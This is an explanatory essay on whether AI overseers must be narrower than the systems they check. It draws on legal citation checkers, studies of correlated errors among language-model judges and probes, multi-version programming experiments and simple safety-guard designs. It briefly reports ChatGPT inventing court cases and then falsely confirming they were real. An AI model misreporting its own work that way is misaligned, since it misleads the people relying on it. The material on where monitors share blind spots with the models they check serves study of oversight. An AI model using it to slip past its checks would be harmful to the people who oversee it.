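# Must an effective AI overseer be narrower than the system it checks?

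## The claim and the different things "narrower" can mean

AI oversight means judging what an AI system produces or does, with the power to accept it, reject it or flag it for someone else. The judge, or *overseer*, may be a person, a program, another AI system or a mixture of these. Each component that returns a verdict on an output is a *checker*. Much of the current interest is in large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they write fluent legal, medical and technical prose whether or not it is true. People cannot read all of it, so developers use machines for part of the checking and must decide how specialised those machines should be. Some people believe a checker must be narrower than the system it checks, because one able to do the same job would make the same mistakes.

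When a lawyer asks a language model to draft a brief, a written argument that relies on earlier court decisions, the model sometimes invents the decisions. A second program can check whether each cited case exists and do nothing else. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents a real tool that does this. The tool finds the case citations in a text and searches for each one's volume, reporter (the series of books that prints the decisions) and page among 18,119,492 citations in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. For "576 U.S. 644" it returns the record of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, and for "1 U.S. 200" it returns "not found". It does not look up statutes or law journals. The tool could not write any of the brief, but it can catch an error in it.

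### Yeomans's argument

Charles Yeomans, a technology executive, turned this kind of observation into a general argument in July 2026, in RTInsights' *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn’t. Should It?* (2026). Laid out step by step, it runs:

1. A useful supervisor must not share the failure modes of the system it supervises.
2. A system that could do the language model's job would share the model's architecture, meaning its basic design.
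3. Systems that share an architecture share failure modes.
4. So a useful supervisor cannot do the language model's job, and is narrow.

The link between architecture and failure rests on statistics. A language model's errors depend on what was likely in its training data, so two models trained on largely the same internet text will tend to make the same mistakes, and ten of them can vote unanimously for one wrong answer. Yeomans's most vivid evidence is the first lawyer whom a court sanctioned for invented citations. The lawyer had grown suspicious and asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT said they were. But ChatGPT was checking its own output, which is the easiest case for the argument. Experiments are needed to show how far separately built models share mistakes.

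Requiring a supervisor to share no failure modes with the model it checks is also stricter than necessary, because a supervisor that cannot detect half of the model's mistakes can still catch the rest.

The claim that doing the same job means sharing an architecture looks weaker still. Yeomans says it holds "by definition", but a human lawyer can draft a brief without having a language model's architecture. His own essay supplies another counterexample. He writes that aviation requires primary and backup hydraulics to share no common failure mode, yet the two systems do exactly the same job.

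Even if the rest of the argument holds, it shows only that the supervisor cannot do the language model's job, not that the supervisor is narrow. A bad language model cannot do that job either, but that doesn't make it specialised. Yeomans describes a supervisor that checks whether a claim is grounded, whether it matches what is already established, and whether it should pass. Those questions are few, but they apply to a contract, a diagnosis or a physics lecture, and a machine that could answer them in every field would need very broad knowledge.

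Yeomans lists five requirements for a supervisor: a separate architecture, its own lasting record of what is true, authority to withhold an answer, continuous learning where it is used, and reasons that a human investigator can follow. Narrowness is not one of them. The citation lookup does well on the separate architecture and the independent record, but it has no authority of its own, since somebody else decides what happens after "not found". Withholding answers makes the remaining ones safer but leaves fewer of them. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a benchmark of six ways to make language models more reliable, in which voting and self-correction recovered no accuracy and only held back doubtful records.

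Yeomans has a commercial interest here. He is chief executive and co-founder of Atombeam, whose current product, Neurpac, compacts data in transit. The company is also developing what it calls a Persistent Cognitive Machine, meant to learn continuously and refuse conclusions that the evidence does not support. These aims resemble parts of his list. In StartEngine's *Founder Q&A* (2026), a March interview promoting a share offering, Yeomans put the machine at technology readiness level 4–5 out of 9, running on prototype hardware and not shipping. So Atombeam was not selling such a supervisor that spring. The interview also describes the machine as a different way to build AI, and states explicitly that its protection against false conclusions is not a filter on top of a model. Yeomans's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere.

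### What the analogies support

Yeomans relies most on a comparison with air traffic control. The controller does not fly the plane and could not land it better than the pilot, but she can keep the pilot off the wrong runway. This shows that an overseer can be useful without being able to do the job it oversees, but not that the inability makes it useful. A controller who gained a pilot's licence would direct traffic just as well as before. Controller and pilot are also both human, with the same kind of brain and the same tendency to tire, so in Yeomans's terms they share an architecture. The controller has different information, because she can see traffic that the pilot cannot. A language model with access to a case database has the same advantage over a language model without one.

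The bank's risk officer in Yeomans's example is independent in a different sense. The officer does not report to the trading desk, which keeps the desk from pressuring the person who judges its trades. This separates their interests and lines of command but doesn't limit how much the officer knows about trading, so a former trader could hold the post.

Some of his other examples count against the conclusion. He notes that surgeons have "second attendings", but a second attending is a fully qualified surgeon who could perform the operation. The reactor monitor with its own power supply supports his conclusion better, because it is both separate and limited. So does the surgical checklist. He writes that deaths fell by nearly half when the World Health Organization piloted a checklist in eight hospitals. A checklist is very narrow, but the surgical teams using it knew much more than was on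 it. The example therefore shows that a narrow tool can help, but leaves open whether a broad overseer would have failed.

### Five senses of "narrower"

"Narrower" can mean at least five things. A checker may handle fewer subjects or questions than the system it checks. It may be less capable at the same tasks. It may be smaller, which for a language model means having fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its output or authority may be more restricted, so that it can answer only yes or no. Or it may work by a simpler or different mechanism, such as fixed rules in place of learned patterns.

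Restricted output is the kind of narrowness most easily mistaken for specialisation. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that writes no text. Ferreira (2026), in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs that's 193x faster*, says it exists strictly to evaluate statements and make decisions. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, points out that "no hallucinations" is close to a guarantee by definition, since a model that can only pick from fixed labels cannot invent a court case. Such a model can still choose the wrong label, and Neely adds that it leaves no written reasoning. That would count against it under Yeomans's requirement that a supervisor explain its verdicts.

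Four possible overseers, each compared with a large general language model, show how the properties combine. One is a proof-checking program, which tests whether every step of a formally written proof follows from stated rules. Another is a fine-tuned grader, a large general model trained further to score answers and do nothing else.

| Overseer | Fewer subjects or questions? | Less capable at the same tasks? | Smaller? | Restricted output? | Simpler or different mechanism? |
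|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-checking program | Yes, formal proofs only | Yes, it cannot draft anything | Yes | Yes, accept or reject | Yes, fixed rules |
| Small general language model | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Large model fine-tuned only to grade | No | Not necessarily | No | Yes, scores only | No |
| Human specialist | Yes | Not in the specialist's own field | No meaningful comparison | No, unless the role limits it | Different, but hardly simpler |

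Only the proof checker is narrower in every column, which may be why people so readily think of such programs as the model of a good overseer. The small language model is weak as well as small, but it covers every subject. The grader differs from the system it checks mainly in its output.

The table has two pairs of columns that nearly match, and further cases are needed to separate the columns in each pair. Size and capability usually go together, but not always. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had several general models search legal databases for faulty citations. Qwen3.5-27B found 59.8% of the faults, and GPT-OSS 120B, more than four times its size, found 57.7%. The gap is within the margin of error, but the larger model showed no advantage on this task.

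The other pair of meanings, subjects and mechanism, matters more to Yeomans's argument. Legal research tools built on language models cover fewer subjects than a general chatbot but rely on the same kind of model. They still produce false material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. These tools write answers rather than check them, so the figures don't measure how well specialised checkers work, but they do show that covering fewer subjects can leave the failure in place when the mechanism stays the same. Yeomans argues from premises about mechanism to a conclusion about the range of questions. If a different mechanism protects an overseer, a broad checker that also worked differently would serve at least as well, and overseers would be narrow only because of what engineers currently know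 how to build.

The word "narrow", then, is clearer if it refers only to a limited range of subjects or questions. An overseer limited in other ways can be called "weak", "small" or "restricted to verdicts".

### Measuring a checker

Suppose a batch of briefs contains 1,000 citations, 900 correct and 100 wrong. Of the wrong ones, 60 name cases that do not exist, and 40 name real cases but misstate what the court decided. An existence checker flags 54 of the 60 invented cases and misses six because its loose matching pairs them with real cases that have similar names. It flags none of the 40 misstatements. It also flags 45 correct citations that are missing from its database.

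The *detection rate* is the share of actual errors that the checker flags, here 54 out of 100, or 54%. Many papers call this recall. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 54 out of 99, or about 55%. Precision falls when errors are rarer. With ten wrong citations in the thousand, the same checker would raise about 50 false flags and about five true ones.

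*Coverage* is the share of important errors that a checker can test for. An existence checker can test for invented cases but not for misstatements, so its coverage is 60%. Better engineering could raise its detection rate from 54% to at most 60%.

*Soundness* means that everything the checker accepts meets the condition it tests, called the *specification*. This checker is unsound because it accepted six cases that do not exist. Repairing the matching would make it sound with respect to existence, but all 40 misstatements would still pass. Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound but has a false alarm rate of 100%.

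### Three claims of different strength

People who favour narrow overseers may mean that an overseer must be narrower than the system it checks, that being narrower helps, or that a narrow overseer is enough. Any of these can be true while another is false, and different evidence counts against each.

A single broad overseer would disprove the claim that an overseer *must* be narrower if it had a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate on the kinds of errors that systems like it make. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu and colleagues, provides part of such a counterexample. They took 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, and planted errors in many of them. The best checker was GPT-5, a general model from 2025, using search tools. It found every non-existent case, 97.1% of mismatched case names, 82.6%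 of altered quotations and 84.0% of misrepresented holdings. It found only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

That is strong detection from a broad system, but only 47.6% of its flags were correct, and GPT-5 had not written the faults itself. The researchers made most of them by altering citations, partly with another model, so the test doesn't measure whether GPT-5 misses the kinds of faults it would produce. A defender of the "must" claim might reply that GPT-5 counts as narrow while it is only checking, but by that standard every overseer is narrow and the claim excludes nothing.

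Testing whether narrowness *helps* requires comparing checkers that differ, as far as possible, only in breadth. The claim is weakened if the broader checkers detect as much at the same false alarm rate. Supporters of the opposite proposal, a broad model built for oversight, would expect that result. The legal evidence is mixed. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial of a citation checker that relies on CourtListener. The checker caught the citations the reviewer had made up, but it also marked valid ones as invalid, some because they carried only a number from Westlaw, a commercial database, and others because the brief abbreviated a party's name.

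Breadth seems to reduce this kind of error. The test set of Liu and colleagues included 129 correct citations for which CourtListener returned nothing. A rule that treats every missing citation as invented would flag all 129. Qwen3.5 flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%, because GPT-5 tended to look elsewhere before deciding. But InfoQ reports that deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules and always return the same result, beat paid models in its benchmark. Whether narrowness helps may well depend on how completely a rule can capture what needs checking.

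The claim that a narrow overseer is *enough* fails wherever errors that matter fall outside its coverage. Court records show this for an existence check, which only looks up whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It held 2,184 cases in October 2026, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor. Social Science Space found that invented citations were the most common type of falsehood in the period up to December 2025, so an existence check is useful. But for *Mata v. Avianca*, the case of the lawyer who asked ChatGPT about its own citations, the database lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. A lookup could have caught at most ten of those eighteen faults.

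In *Geddes v. LoanCare*, a federal court in California imposed a $1,000 sanction on a lawyer in April 2026. Charlotin records two false quotations from case law in the brief but no invented cases, so a checker that only verified that the cited cases exist would not have flagged it.

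## Whether a different kind of checker makes different mistakes

Yeomans wants a supervisor that makes different mistakes from the language model, and he expects a separate architecture to achieve this. Several research groups have measured how much the mistakes of separately built systems overlap. A checker that shares none of the model's mistakes can still make too many of its own, so these results are easier to judge with some idea of how much independence helps.

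### How often two systems accept the same false claim

Suppose a model and its checker each judge the same batch of false claims true or false. Let p₁ be the share the model accepts as true, and p₂ the share the checker accepts. When both accept the same claim, nothing flags it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this *false agreement* in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*.

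If the two systems made their mistakes independently, false agreement would happen at the rate p₁ × p₂, just as two fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time. To allow for shared mistakes, score a system 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both systems accept, so the average of that product is the rate of false agreement. The covariance of the scores is this average minus p₁p₂, and each score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The error correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

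false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is 0 when the two systems' mistakes overlap as often as they would by chance, and 1 when the systems accept exactly the same false claims.

Suppose the model accepts 10% of false claims, and there are two possible checkers. The first makes mistakes independently of the model but accepts 40% of false claims, so the model and checker both accept 0.10 × 0.40, or 4.0%. The second accepts only 10%, but its mistakes correlate with the model's at 0.3. Independent mistakes would give 0.10 × 0.10, and the correlation adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, for a total of 3.7%. The second checker does slightly better because it accepts far fewer false claims.

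The correlated checker misses 10% of false claims overall, but 37% of those the model has already accepted. So a checker's published error rate can greatly understate how often it misses the overseen model's mistakes if the testers used other claims.

The two checkers tie at a correlation of one third. At 0.56, a value researchers have measured among some of the most accurate language models, 6.0% of false claims are still accepted by both the accurate checker and the model. Accuracy, unlike independence, guarantees a limit on false agreement, which can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates. If a checker misses 1% of false claims, at most 1% can be accepted by both, even if the model makes every one of those mistakes too.

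The formula leaves out false alarms. A checker can lower p₂ just by rejecting more claims, so a comparison between checkers is fair only if they accept about the same share.

### Architecture, developer and model family

Before Yeomans wrote, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had run a large test of his premise that a shared architecture leads to shared failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because almost everyone finds certain wrong answers plausible, but the gap is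 wide.

Sharing a base architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Both effects are small next to the roughly 40% agreement that the regression estimates for an average pair with neither in common. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, whoever built them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

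So sharing an architecture does make failures more alike, as Yeomans says. But for his remedy to work, models with different architectures must also fail differently, and here they mostly didn't. This evidence is limited, though, because most large language models are variants of one design, the transformer, so the "different architectures" in such data often differ only modestly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked briefly at Mamba, a design that processes text by another mechanism, and concluded that it "may not be enough to increase diversity", though they describe that analysis as preliminary.

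Their main result was that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If this trend continues, an overseer built from a leading model will share more blind spots with the leading model it checks, just when people have the most trouble seeing them.

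Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

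Gorbett and colleagues tested two possible solutions. They used 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families including Llama and Qwen. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They paired the models on five datasets of true and false claims, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

A checker can read a model's internal state instead of relying on what the model says. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the numbers a model computes while processing it. It is about as simple as a learned checker can be, and it returns only a verdict. At their ordinary settings, pairs of models answering in text both accepted 30.2% of false claims, but the models answered "yes" too readily. When the researchers adjusted the text answers to accept as many claims as the probes did, the figure dropped to 13.3%, compared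 with 9.1% for pairs of probes.

Most of that gain came from the p₁p₂ term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term barely moved, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were about as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 against 0.25). Another kind of probe made errors that were more correlated than those of the text answers. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on labelled examples and gave the text answers no such help. Even with that advantage, using a simple mechanism did not make the errors independent.

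The other option is to take the checker from a different model family. This lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. This is partly because two families had only one model each, both rather inaccurate, and those models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Excluding them removed the rise, but the benefit was still one percentage point or less. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a checker would learn far more by testing the pair than by looking up who made the checker.

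Testing the pair normally requires an answer key, which overseers rarely have. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and an overseer can detect it without knowing which claim is true. With a correction for excess yes answers, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent and look the same as correct agreement.

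They also trained a detector to pick out shared errors among the claims that two probes both accepted. It scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The score fell to about 0.65 on datasets absent from its training, and for some pairs the detector did worse than guessing. Reading both models' internals gave no advantage over reading the better one alone. A more accurate ordinary probe, trained only to tell true claims from false, exposed shared errors best, with a score of 0.90.

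In the study, the models judged only claims that neither had written. Errors may well correlate more when a checker judges text that the overseen model produced.

### Classifiers that return only a verdict

Jev, the TypeSafe model that writes no text, looks like a better candidate for an independent checker. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Jev and Decider are *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer. Every judge scored the same 5,003 items, which were divided into nine test panels. Each item paired a piece of work with one criterion from a marking scheme. The work included chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, essays by language learners and excerpts of dialogue, and human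 raters had already marked it.

The decision models did well as cheap substitutes for the language-model judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. Each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

To see whether the two kinds of judge made different mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took the mistakes Jev was most confident about, twelve from each of the seven panels that use graded scales. The three language-model judges gave 252 verdicts on those 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition would happen anyway, because judges often lean in the same direction on a given criterion. The researchers estimated this expected rate at 50.3%, using other items with the same criterion and the same correct mark. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the mistakes nearly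 as often.

This limits what a decision model can add to a language model. The researchers simulated a system that keeps the cheap classifier's high-confidence verdicts and passes the rest to a language-model judge. With the inexpensive judges as backup, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the confidence cut-off was chosen in hindsight. Among the classifier's mistakes, its confidence was highest on those the backup would also have made.

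Some of the mistakes counted here may not be mistakes. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where those people disagreed with each other. The judges also used the researchers' wording of each criterion, which may have left out conventions that the human raters followed. Any such omission would bias every judge in the same direction, whatever its design.

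The essay panel was an exception to the overall pattern, because the language-model judges there repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than expected. But all 36 of their verdicts in those cases were wrong, and 20 were further from the human mark than the Decider's. A judge that makes a different mistake helps only if somebody notices the disagreement and resolves it correctly.

The Decider is also less separate from general language models than its output suggests. Perplexity made it by further training Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, to return verdicts. Some of its training examples were labeled by an OpenAI model in the same series as one of the judges it was tested against. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that "a judge built differently need not be wrong differently," and it is unclear how differently Perplexity built the Decider. TypeSafe has not disclosed what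 Jev learned from. Knowing that a checker returns only verdicts doesn't tell a buyer where its knowledge came from, so a buyer who wants a checker with a separate origin has to ask.

### How many votes a panel is worth

If one checker shares too many mistakes with the overseen model, an obvious response is to add more checkers and let them vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured what such a panel contributes, using nine models from seven families, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer.

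By a standard statistical formula, k correlated votes carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄) independent ones, where ρ̄ is the average error correlation between pairs. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar models would hardly help, because the total can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many are added.

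All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli estimates that human annotators provide an effective 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three datasets. The comparison with the models favours the humans, because a misconception shared by most of them counts as the correct answer.

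Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar loss in a panel of ten judges, which consisted of five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent votes. They then tested three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each model correctly picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, far higher than among the small models, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

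The average correlation between strong and small models, however, was only 0.07. This is the best evidence in these studies that a different sort of checker can make different mistakes. Suppose the overseen system is one of the three strong judges and is wrong on 8% of the pairs. By the formula, a second strong judge would make the same mistake on about 4.8% of all pairs, and so would expose about 40% of the first judge's errors by disagreeing. A small model would expose more of them, about 55%, even though it is wrong on 34% of pairs, because it would share the first judge's mistakes on only about 3.6% of all pairs.

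But the small model would also raise more false alarms. By the same arithmetic, it would dispute about a third of the strong judge's correct verdicts, while the second strong judge would dispute under 4% of them, and someone would have to settle all those disputes. When the models actually voted, the results were mixed. On one set of preference pairs, the three strong models scored 93.3% by majority vote, against 91.5% for a panel of eleven that mixed strong and small models. On another set, about safe responses, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

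The small models in Hossain and colleagues' test were not narrow either. They judged the same questions as the strong models and differed mainly in being weaker, so any independence they had didn't come from specialisation.

### Checkers that learned nothing from the internet

A defender of narrow overseers can object that all these experiments compare learned systems with other learned systems. Jev, the Decider, the probes and the nine judges were all trained, most of them probably on overlapping data. The results therefore don't cover a checker that follows fixed rules or takes a physical measurement.

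This reply is right for some checkers. The citation lookup makes errors when its database has gaps or when it matches names too loosely. Those causes have little to do with why a language model invents a case, since the lookup doesn't depend on how plausible a case sounds. None of the studies of language-model judges gives a reason to expect a high correlation between the lookup's errors and the model's.

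But the absence of shared training data doesn't guarantee independence, as software engineers learned long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, they hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using a vote among the versions' outputs. They calculated the benefit by assuming that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

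Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on a million more. Six never failed, and the rest gave the right output more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

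Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher was not the explanation. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, since an earlier experiment had already helped to debug it. They pointed to parts of the problem that are difficult. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer had dealt with only one of the two cases. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small program, and it concluded only that writing several versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

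Two checkers that share no data, design or author can still make correlated mistakes if they find the same claims hard. Suppose half of the false claims are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 45%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent within each half. Each checker misses 25% overall, so if their mistakes were independent overall, both would miss 6.25% of the false claims. Instead, they both miss 0.25% of the easy half and 20.25% of the hard half, which averages 10.25% and gives a correlation of 0.21.

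Difficult items do not seem to fully explain why language models make the same mistakes. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed about it. In the main test, difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. A finer division of the items raised this to 13.5%. Some items may be hard for machines in ways that human disagreement doesn't reveal. Still, Yeomans's explanation, that models trained on similar text pick up similar errors, could account for much of the remaining gap.

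The students' programs suggest a better version of his argument. The students shared no training data, but their programs all did the same job and failed where it was hard. This supports the worry that a checker doing the same work will make the same mistakes, though it points to the work as the cause, not the architecture. A lookup avoids those mistakes because it answers a different, easier question, using evidence the drafting model did not consult. But a broad system can answer that question too, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

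Physical checks can also share weaknesses. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a common vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Yeomans's hydraulics example assumes that engineers have already found and removed such causes, which takes deliberate work beyond installing a second system.

Rule-based checkers also have to be written, and increasingly language models write them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding tools in place of students. The tools produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed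 the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had some failures, and in 81 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of that drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each.

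*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five versions raised the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently, and that proportion fell below 30% when one model had written every version. Changing the programming language or the style of prompt mattered much less than changing the model. So if one language model writes both a program and the rules that check it, the rules may contain the same misunderstanding as the program, even though they run without any learned component.

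The formula also applies to errors outside a checker's coverage. The checker accepts every false claim of this kind, so p₂ is 1 and false agreement equals p₁. Correlation can't be measured here because the checker's verdict never varies. A citation lookup doesn't depend on ChatGPT, but that independence doesn't help it catch a brief that misrepresents a real case.

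## Whether a simple checker is easier to trust

A narrow overseer may be worth having even if its mistakes are not independent of those of the system it checks. Reactor and aircraft engineers often let a small mechanism overrule a complicated one because they can read the small one's whole design, test it thoroughly and sometimes prove that it works. They can do none of this for a large neural network. Proof-checking software relies on the same idea, since its users need to trust only a small kernel that checks each step.

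This argument favours simplicity and supports narrowness only indirectly. A checker with fewer questions to answer can usually be simpler, but it isn't always. A neural network that only looks for tumours is narrow, yet nobody can prove that it works.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why testing cannot replace this kind of understanding when failures must be extremely rare. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one critical failure per billion flying hours. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testers would therefore need about a billion failure-free hours, which is 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. But if engineers understand the design well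 enough to be 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, the same failure-free test justifies expecting about ten times as many further hours without failure.

### How a guard works

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described the standard arrangement in 2001, in a paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers call it the Simplex architecture. As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, the combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another. It works like this:

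1. A complex controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action.
2. A simple monitor checks whether the action would keep the system within safe limits, with enough margin for a fallback to work.
3. If it would, the action goes ahead.
4. If it would not, control passes to the fallback, a simple controller that engineers have verified.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with automatic emergency braking in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). The complex controller is the AI that drives the car. The guard uses a simple sensor, such as radar, and equations for how the car moves. Its fallback is to brake. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong assurance within a tightly limited operating domain, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph", but they do not think such a guard can make driving safe in general.

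The limits that make the guard easy to verify also reduce its coverage. Bloomfield and Rushby mention tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. The guard may also brake unnecessarily, or brake hard where slowing earlier would have been enough, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

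A guard that covered more hazards would have to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. That generally takes machine learning, so the guard would no longer be simple enough to verify. It could instead use the driving AI's detections, but then it would miss any pedestrian the driving AI missed.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers. Suppose the driving AI classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A second AI, built for safety, could treat the object as an unidentified obstruction and change lanes earlier. Nobody can prove that the second AI works, but it only has to make emergency braking rarer. Nuclear plants have a similar middle layer between normal control and emergency shutdown. So a broader, unproven overseer is useful even in a design that depends on a simple guard.

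### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculated how much a simple second system adds to reliability. The work grew out of the problem of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 occasions when the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

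Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If both numbers are known, then:

probability that the whole system fails on a random demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof starts from the fact that the whole system fails only if both A and B fail. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Under that assumption, the probability of a system failure is the probability that A fails on a given demand and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a failure of A is no evidence about whether B has a fault, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

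Suppose p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, and 100 reactors each have their own simple system built to this standard. In 99 of them, the simple system is perfect and the reactor always shuts down when it should. In the other, the simple system is no help, and the reactor fails to shut down on 1 demand in 1,000. Across all 100 reactors, that is 1 failure in 100,000 demands.

The calculation avoids the problem of shared failures that Knight and Leveson found in their students' programs. It already assumes that a faulty B fails on every demand on which A fails, so correlated errors can't make the result any worse.

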